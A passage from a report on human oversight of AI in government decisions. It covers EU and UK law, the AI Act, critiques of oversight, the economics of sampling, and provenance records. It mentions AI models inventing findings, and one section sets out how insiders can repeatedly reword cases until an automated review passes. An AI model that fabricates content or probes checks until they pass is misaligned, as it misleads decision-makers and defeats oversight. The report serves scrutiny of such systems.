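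The manual step that Australia's Robodebt scheme added in 2017 would have met the timing requirement, since the official acted before the demand went out, but probably not the information requirement, because the official presumably had only the person's annual income.

The Dutch authority is more demanding about competence. Its 2024 advice requires the official to know how the selection rule or algorithm works and how it influences the final decision. This is reasonable for a short list of written rules, but few caseworkers could do it for a model trained on thousands of old files. An office that takes the requirement seriously may therefore have to choose a simpler model or give officials the main reasons for each score. The final Dutch guidance also requires assessors to consider all relevant factors, including ones the algorithm did not use, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch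 Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*.

The ICO's list of criteria doesn't mention time, but the Dutch authority's *Better decision-making with AI* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025) warns that time pressure can affect the outcome of a review. Time is the easiest of the four to check from outside. An official who closes 90 cases in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has an average of five minutes for each. If a typical file takes 20 minutes to read, she can't have read most of them.

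The Dutch draft also suggested ways to test reviewers, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions* (2025). An organisation can count how often reviewers depart from the machine's output, or run "mystery shopping" tests, which presumably means planting test cases in their normal work.

Breaking the rules on automated decisions can lead to large fines. In October 2026 the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* announced a fine against Uber for automatically suspending drivers' accounts when its system suspected fraud or customers' ratings were too low. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, and Uber has appealed. The Dutch authority found that the decisions were fully automated, so the case gives little guidance on how much human review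 would have been enough.

### How British law has moved away from EU law

Britain kept the GDPR's rules when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox describes the change in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* as a move from a ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards.

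| | EU | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| May a machine alone make a significant decision about a person? | Only under a contract, a law or explicit consent | Usually, with safeguards |
| What if it uses sensitive data, such as health records? | Only with explicit consent, or for reasons of substantial public interest | Only with explicit consent, or under a contract or law and for reasons of substantial public interest |
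| Where does the test of meaningful involvement come from? | Regulators' guidelines and court rulings | The Act itself, which regulators interpret |

British courts may take SCHUFA into account but don't have to follow it, because the CJEU decided it after Britain had left.

Failing the test of meaningful human involvement now has different consequences in the EU and the UK. An EU benefits office that can't show that a person really reviewed a decision has broken the ban on solely automated decisions, unless an exception applies. In the UK the decision would also count as automated, but it would usually be lawful if the office provided the required safeguards.

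Under both laws, an office can also avoid the safeguards for automated decisions by adding a human reviewer. This helps the claimant if the reviewer properly examines the case, but a reviewer who approves everything may leave the claimant worse off than full automation would, because the office can deny that the claimant has a right to ask for human review. The claimant would first have to prove that the existing review was not real, and the evidence for that is in the office's files.

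The British rules could matter for IPIC, the Home Office tool that recommends actions in immigration cases. If officials really review each recommendation, the rules on automated decisions don't apply. If they approve them without real review, the stricter conditions might apply, because the tool uses health data. The Home Office could also argue that IPIC doesn't make decisions of its own, since it says the tool only applies written rules. In its draft, the ICO says that a system isn't making its own decision when it applies a simple rule set in advance by a human, such as a shop's rule to accept only certain payment cards. That rule is much simpler than a recommendation about deportation.

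The details are still unsettled. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) cites evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The Information Commission replaced the ICO on 30 September 2026, and in mid-November it still listed its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. It must also write a code of practice that courts have to take into account, but the code is not expected to take effect before 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. The law firm Kennedys, in *The UK DUA Act’s Reform Pillars*, advises organisations to watch for regulations that define "meaningful" as well.

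### What the AI Act adds

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, a court looks at whether a human took part in a particular decision. The EU's AI Act sets requirements for the system itself, and those for high-risk systems generally still apply when an office adds a reviewer or a person makes the final decision.

The Act lists the uses that count as high-risk. In government, the main ones are:

- deciding who is eligible for public benefits and services, and whether to reduce, withdraw or reclaim them
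- certain police work, such as assessing how reliable evidence is
- examining applications for asylum, visas and residence permits
- helping judges to research and interpret facts and law
- admitting students, marking their work, and hiring or managing staff

A system on this list is not considered high-risk if it only does a narrow or preparatory task and poses no significant risk, but this exemption does not apply if it profiles people. The Dutch childcare model would have been high-risk. A tool that summarises asylum interviews is harder to classify, because its supplier could call the summary preparatory, while an applicant could reply that it shaped how the caseworker saw her claim.

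Suppliers must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use, which includes being able to interpret and override its output, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*. They must also enable the people overseeing it to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Awareness may not achieve much, since professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment who had been warned about a discriminatory tool still let it influence their choices.

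The Act is stricter about systems that identify people from biometric data, such as face recognition. Before an organisation acts on a match, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify it. According to the text of the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, one of them can be the person operating the system. Working separately matters most, because a second person who relies on the first adds no real check. EU or national law can drop the second check for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate, and a false match in these areas can lead to someone being detained.

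Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to follow the supplier's instructions, monitor how the system performs and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. The organisation must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. If the system helps to make decisions about people, the organisation must tell them so.

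These duties don't apply yet. They were due to apply in August 2026 for the uses listed above, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, delayed them until 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026.

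Nobody has settled how an inspector would test whether human oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on how well overseers perform. An inspector can use a checklist to confirm that the screen has an override button and that staff attended a course, but needs an experiment to find out whether staff press the button when the system is wrong. The delay gives governments more than a year to run such experiments on their own systems.

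### Why a minister's briefing falls outside these laws

If a language model invented a finding when summarising the evaluation for the rural-bus grant submission, the minister might end the grant because of it. Article 22 wouldn't apply, because she would still have made the decision herself and it would concern a bus service, not an identifiable person. Drafting a policy paper isn't on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses either. In ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026), the British regulator similarly says that using AI to summarise a meeting will usually fall outside the rules.

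Some papers that reach ministers concern individuals. If a model recommends in a submission that a named man be deported, and the minister always follows the model's recommendations, the man's lawyers could use the same arguments as OQ. The GDPR also requires organisations to keep personal data accurate, so a false claim about him in the submission could break the law whether the minister or the model made the decision.

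Article 22 protects individuals but not organisations, so the whaling museum could not have relied on it if the American humanities grants had been European. A scholar who lost her stipend would have had a better case, but the government could have argued that ChatGPT had assessed her project rather than her.

Under Article 50 of the AI Act, an organisation that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on a matter of public interest has to disclose that AI produced it. This could cover a consultation paper, but not if a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. A government could easily claim that exception. The rule also doesn't cover confidential submissions, because they aren't published.

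The gap exists because these laws give rights to people who face a powerful organisation alone, while a minister has officials to advise her and a parliament to hold her to account. But those officials can only check what they know about, and neither law requires anyone to tell the minister that a model wrote part of her briefing. A claimant who loses a small benefit to an automated decision can demand an explanation of how the system reached it, but the passengers who lose their buses because of an invented evaluation have no such right and may never learn that the evaluation didn't exist.

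## Proposals for deciding what may be accepted unchecked

Most governments that regulate automated advice rely on a person to catch its mistakes. Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that people are mostly bad at this, and that agencies should have to justify a system before anyone uses it. A department that has justified its system still has to decide how much of the output to check. Simple arithmetic helps with that decision, but it omits some of the most important considerations.

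### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Green collected 41 laws, guidelines, manuals and court rulings that describe how people should oversee government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by a machine, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Another 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. He found no precise definition of "meaningful" in any of the seven, though regulators have since published criteria.

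He then compared these policies with research on how people use algorithms, and found that most of it counted against them. Police in London believed that matches from a face recognition system were correct three times as often as they really were. American judges override risk scores, but often to detain people when the recommendation was to release them. Explanations of an algorithm's output didn't reliably help either.

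Green's second objection is that a promise of human oversight makes a poor system look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useful only if it can change sentences, in which case it has to be good enough to do so.

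Oversight also shifts blame onto lower-ranking staff. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man because of a false face recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators, and the force disciplined a detective and his commanding officer. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. He and the companies that supplied the system had far more influence over its error rate than the detective did.

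This second objection is harder to prove than the first. The 41 documents show that policymakers treat oversight as a safeguard, but they don't show that agencies would have rejected their worst systems if oversight had not been available. The Detroit case is still a good reason to ask who chose a tool before asking who failed to correct its errors.

### Justifying a system before anyone uses it

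Under Green's alternative, an agency would first write a report on whether the algorithm should be used in the decision at all. He would forbid some uses outright, including police face recognition. For the rest, the answer would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how well the algorithm has performed in rigorous tests.

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs a lot of discretion |
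|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide; the algorithm helps only where research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm decides, mostly or entirely | People decide; the algorithm helps only where research shows a benefit |

If the agency wants people and the algorithm to work together, it has to show that they do so successfully. Green suggests testing the combination on members of the public first, because that is quick and cheap, and then on the officials who would use it. The agency would publish its report, and an elected body or a public consultation would have to approve it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure for surveillance technology, which city departments can't use until the council agrees.

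Green wrote about decisions on individuals, but the table also applies to ministerial advice. Deciding whether to renew the rural-bus grant takes a lot of discretion, so a language model should help only where tests show that it improves the result. The British trials of Copilot didn't count the errors that reached ministers, so a department relying on those trials could not yet meet Green's standard.

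### Evidence that people catch some errors

The best evidence against Green's pessimism is an earlier study of Allegheny County by De-Arteaga and colleagues. They found that call screeners overrode many of the faulty risk scores that a software error had produced. They also found that 21% of investigations led to a new case after the tool's launch, compared with 18% before, so the tool and the screeners together may have been slightly better at choosing which families to investigate. Green mentions the study but contrasts it with others in which wrong advice made experts perform worse.

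Both can be true because the screeners had their own evidence about each family. The Allegheny result therefore supports giving reviewers their own evidence, but it doesn't show that requiring an extra signature would help.

Green also holds oversight to a high standard, asking whether it reliably protects people from a bad algorithm. It often doesn't, but a reviewer who finds a third of the errors may still be worth paying for. He doesn't apply the same test to the human decisions he would keep by default, even though people also make mistakes and have prejudices. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, notes that correcting one biased official on appeal does little about the thousands of others, while correcting a shared system improves every case it handles. However, a fault in a shared system also affects every case.

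### What one check is worth

Suppose a share *e* of a tool's outputs contains an error, a reviewer has a chance *d* of detecting each error, and an undetected error causes an average loss of *L*. The expected loss per output is *eL* without a check and *e*(1 − *d*)*L* + *c* with a check that costs *c*. The check is therefore worth doing when *edL* is greater than *c*.

If 2% of outputs are wrong, the reviewer catches 60% of the errors and each error costs £5,000, checking an output is worth 0.02 × 0.6 × £5,000, or £60. That justifies up to an hour and a half of checking by an official whose time costs £40 an hour. If an error costs only £500, the check is worth £6, or nine minutes of the official's time.

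Under the same rule, the value of further checks falls quickly. After the first review, 0.8% of the outputs are still wrong. A second review that catches 60% of these errors is worth £24 in the £5,000 case, and a third that catches 60% of the rest is worth £9.60. These values assume that each reviewer can find errors the previous one missed. If the second reviewer looks only for the same surface signs as the first, the second review is worth almost nothing.

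Reviewers also introduce errors, as Green's judges did when they overrode good advice. Suppose the reviewer in the £500 case wrongly changes 1% of the correct outputs, and each wrong change costs £500. With 98% of outputs correct, this costs an average of £4.90 per output (0.98 × 0.01 × £500), leaving only £1.10 of the £6.

*A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI* (Sarker, 2026) proposes a related rule for companies and public bodies. A machine should answer only if the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm by more than the cost of a qualified review. Its sources must also be authoritative enough, so an answer based on a repealed regulation fails however high the model's confidence. Sarker has tested the framework only on simulated decisions, but the condition about sources is a useful addition because a drafter can often tell whether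 a source is authoritative even when she doesn't know the model's error rate.

### What the rule leaves out

The first difficulty is deciding whose loss *L* measures. A department that wrongly refuses someone £500 keeps the money unless she appeals, so if it counts only its own costs, it may conclude that checking refusals wastes money. The calculation has to include her loss too, and £500 matters much more to someone with no savings than to the department.

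Even with her loss included, the rule lets the department ignore a right when enforcing it costs too much. A claimant who meets the conditions for a benefit is entitled to it whether or not a check was good value. Sarker avoids this problem by treating law, rights and safety as limits on what a system may do, so a saving elsewhere can't make up for breaking them.

Some harms can't sensibly be given a monetary value. If an official wrongly deports a man to a country where he is killed, no later correction helps him, so somebody has to check the decision before it takes effect. A department can reverse a wrongly refused parking permit after a complaint, so it may reasonably wait for one. Canada's directive avoids putting a monetary value on harm by setting the amount of review according to a system's risk level.

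The rule also treats each error as separate, when one fault in a machine may affect thousands of cases. Suppose a faulty template puts the wrong sum in 200 of 10,000 letters, and each error costs £500. Under the rule, checking one letter is worth £6. But if officials check 100 letters before posting any, they have a 70% chance of finding at least one error, which would let them correct the template and save £100,000. Each of those 100 checks is therefore worth about £700. Robodebt's income averaging was a fault of this kind. Staff who examined individual debts noticed it, but their managers didn't act on what they found.

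Finally, some checks are part of the decision itself and can't be skipped even if the machine is usually right. If the law gives a power to a named official, as it gave the power over American humanities grants to the agency's chair, that official can't hand it to a machine. And a department that must give someone reasons for a refusal needs a person who understands the case well enough to explain it.

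### What a sample can show

Where none of these objections applies, a department may want to accept most outputs unchecked and examine a random sample. Caputo recommends this for large benefit and licensing systems, because officials can estimate those systems' rates of error and bias.

A department that randomly checks 300 outputs and finds no errors can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of outputs contain an error its checkers would detect. If a share *q* of outputs contains such an error, the chance of finding none in *n* random checks is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, which is about 5% when *q* is 1% and *n* is 300. If the checkers catch only 60% of errors, the true rate could be as high as 1%/0.6, or about 1.7%.

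| Random checks, no errors found | Upper limit on detectable errors | Upper limit on all errors, if checkers catch 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 9.7% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% |

The last column depends on the checkers catching 60% of errors, and a department can find out whether they do only by giving them outputs with planted errors. If nobody has measured the catch rate, a sample with no reported errors may mean only that the checkers didn't look carefully.

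A low average error rate can also hide a group for whom the tool always fails. Suppose it misreads every claim written in Welsh, and these make up 0.3% of the total. A random sample of 300 claims has a 41% chance of containing none of them. In a system with 100,000 claims, 300 people would get wrong decisions, and the sample could miss them all. The department would do better to draw separate samples from the groups it has reason to worry about.

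A sample also describes only the system that produced it, and a supplier may replace the model behind a drafting tool without changing anything on the screen. Caputo proposes legally requiring agencies to give notice and update their records when such a change significantly alters the outcomes, the factors behind them or the people affected. A department could use the same criteria to decide when to draw a new sample.

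Checking a sample of AI outputs suits tasks that officials repeat thousands of times, such as sorting consultation replies. It is much less informative about rare kinds of submission. A minister deciding on the bus grant gains little from knowing that 99% of her department's summaries are accurate if nobody has read the evaluation behind the one she was given.

### Better models and less careful readers

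A better model lowers *e*, which makes each check less valuable. It may also lower *d*. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite experiments in which people relied on a system more when they saw, or were told, that it was more accurate. Green adds that people's skills deteriorate when a machine does part of their work, and that training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. A reviewer who used to find one error in every 50 summaries may now read 200 before finding one, and it is hard to read the 200th as carefully as the first.

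The figures below are invented, but they show how much depends on the size of each change.

| | Outputs with an error | Errors the reviewer catches | Errors left in 10,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present model, careful reviewer | 2% | 60% | 80 |
| Much better model, careful reviewer | 0.5% | 60% | 20 |
| Much better model, inattentive reviewer | 0.5% | 20% | 40 |
| Somewhat better model, no real review | 1% | 0% | 100 |

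In the third row, the department is still better off than before. If each error costs £5,000, the value of the check has fallen from £60 to £5, so the department might reasonably drop the routine check and spend the time on sampling. In the last row, the improved model has made the results worse, but everyone involved would probably think the results were better because they see fewer errors than they used to.

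Planting errors in a few test papers would show which row a department is in, and might also keep reviewers alert.

### Keeping a record of what the machine wrote

In *When AI writes the first draft, public bodies still own the record*, Hopkins draws on his experience in British policing and safeguarding to recommend how officials can create a provenance record. He says officials should keep the original source, keep the AI's unedited draft when the document could affect someone's rights or services, record who changed what, and link the main statements to the passages that support them.

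Hopkins's best argument is that unrecorded corrections make a tool look more reliable than it is. Suppose a tool makes a serious mistake in ten of every 100 summaries, and a conscientious official corrects nine of them. The finished files then contain only one mistake per 100 summaries. If the department stops reviewing summaries because the files look good, all ten mistakes will remain. To decide whether it can accept the tool's output unchecked, the department therefore has to sample the uncorrected drafts, not the finished files. Hopkins suggests logging serious corrections as "near misses" and counting how often staff make them.

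He also warns that a summary can mislead without containing a false statement, for instance by making a witness's hesitant account sound confident. To catch this, someone has to compare the summary with a record of the interview, which the department must have kept.

For the bus submission, a useful entry might record that a model summarised the evaluation, and that the drafter compared the passenger figures with page 14 and changed "rose" to "fell". The senior official could read that in seconds, whereas she would learn almost nothing from an entry that read only "AI used, human reviewed". Sarker would have organisations record much more, including the versions of the model and the prompt, the reasons for any override and the eventual outcome. That makes sense for a system that scores claims, but a drafter with a deadline would soon fill in such a form carelessly.

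Records take time to keep and have other drawbacks. Sarker warns that they can leak confidential information. Officials who expect journalists to read their prompts may move to private accounts, which was how most staff in Tromsø already used ChatGPT. A drafter can also falsely record that she opened a page. Even then, the record identifies who claimed to have done the check, which an ordinary signature doesn't. Hopkins offers experience and argument but no trial, so nobody yet knows how many errors such records would prevent.

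### Using AI to scrutinise government

Caputo thinks AI could make government easier to hold to account. Expert agencies handle problems that judges, legislators and the public struggle to understand, so American courts mostly check whether an agency followed the right procedure and gave reasons. Agencies respond by producing longer records. The Environmental Protection Agency took three years to revise one limit on fine particles in the air, processing 700,000 comments and writing a 200-page introduction to the rule.

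A language model could make such a record easier to read. A legislator's assistant could ask which assumptions produced the estimate of benefits and how changing one would affect the result. Instead of a standard letter, a claimant who was refused could get an explanation that refers to her own evidence. Caputo would keep AI out of the final choice when a decision depends on values, such as how much economic disruption to accept for cleaner air, because a machine's answer could make a political choice look like a technical one.

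He proposes a "Model and System Dossier" to make the government's own use of AI reviewable. It would record what each system does, how the agency tested it, who is responsible for it, and whether the people reviewing its output really use their discretion. Courts would then ask whether the agency had audited the system properly, rather than judge the algorithm themselves. This resembles Green's demand for justification in advance, but a court could enforce it afterwards.

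Like Canada's questionnaire, the dossier would help most with systems that make the same kind of decision many times. It would not have exposed the football match that Copilot invented for West Midlands Police. It also depends on agencies declaring what they use, and in the humanities grants case the government's first record left out ChatGPT.

A further problem arises if the overseers use AI too. An agency that runs the chatbot explaining its own proposal can slant the answers. Caputo recognises this risk and proposes outside reviews of samples. A parliamentary assistant who summarises a department's paper with the same model that drafted it may miss what the model missed the first time. Links to the original documents reduce both risks.

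### Procedures that a successor can exploit

Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, argues that good oversight procedures can become dangerous after an election. To use AI lawfully, a government has to turn broad laws into stable tests that an action either passes or fails. Those tests expose violations today, but a later government can also use them to see exactly which abuses would pass.

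In Peterson's mathematical model, one government decides how widely to use AI and how precisely to standardise the review. Its successor inherits the system and may want to abuse its powers. An abusive successor can break the law openly, which is easy to detect from the records, or look for harmful actions in the legal grey area that still pass the tests. Once open violations are too risky, making the tests more uniform and easier to audit can increase the danger, because insiders can more easily learn what will pass. In the model, later democratic governments may also struggle to undo such a system.

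His example is a leader who wants a regulator to harass political opponents. Without AI, the leader has to persuade many officials to read the rules selectively, and some will refuse or talk to a journalist. With an automated review, a few loyal staff can reword each case until it passes. If every rewording has a 10% chance of getting through, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 will.

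This is a theory about what could happen, with no data on how often it does. A determined administration may not bother with such a subtle method. With the American humanities grants, DOGE overruled the official who had the legal power to decide. But allowing repeated attempts is a weakness even when nobody means harm. A British official who uses the Submissions Checker in DBT Assist can keep editing until it flags no more problems, and her final draft won't show her team leader what it flagged at first.

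Peterson wants governments to limit how easily insiders can probe the system while keeping it visible to those who oversee it. He doesn't conclude that they should abandon records or standard procedures. They could, for example, record failed attempts as well as successful ones and send both to an auditor whom the minister can't dismiss. The auditor could then see whether an approval came on the first attempt or the 20th.

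### AI advice inside the cabinet

Two governments have given AI systems titles at the highest level. In June 2025 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026 and would also advise the boards of federal bodies and government companies. He said it would support decisions, analyse them immediately and give technical advice, which leaves the ministers to decide.

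If the system comments on a proposal during a meeting, it responds too quickly for anyone but the ministers present to check its output, as when a minister consults a chatbot herself. They could ask for the source of any figure that would change their minds, and postpone the item if nobody can provide it.

Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a system called Diella as minister for public procurement in September 2025. Diella had started that January as an assistant on e-Albania, the government's website for public services, and until then had only helped people obtain official documents. The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. Rama said that Diella would gradually take over decisions on public tenders.

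Whether a machine should award contracts depends on the tender. Green's approach could allow a well-tested system to choose the cheapest bid that meets fixed conditions, because that takes little discretion. Judging which architect has the best design for a school takes much more. Before Diella awards anything, Albania could run it on 300 closed tenders of the simpler kind and have procurement specialists look for mistakes. Even if they found none, the true error rate could still be 1.7%, assuming they catch 60% of mistakes. A losing bidder would also still need a person who could explain the decision.
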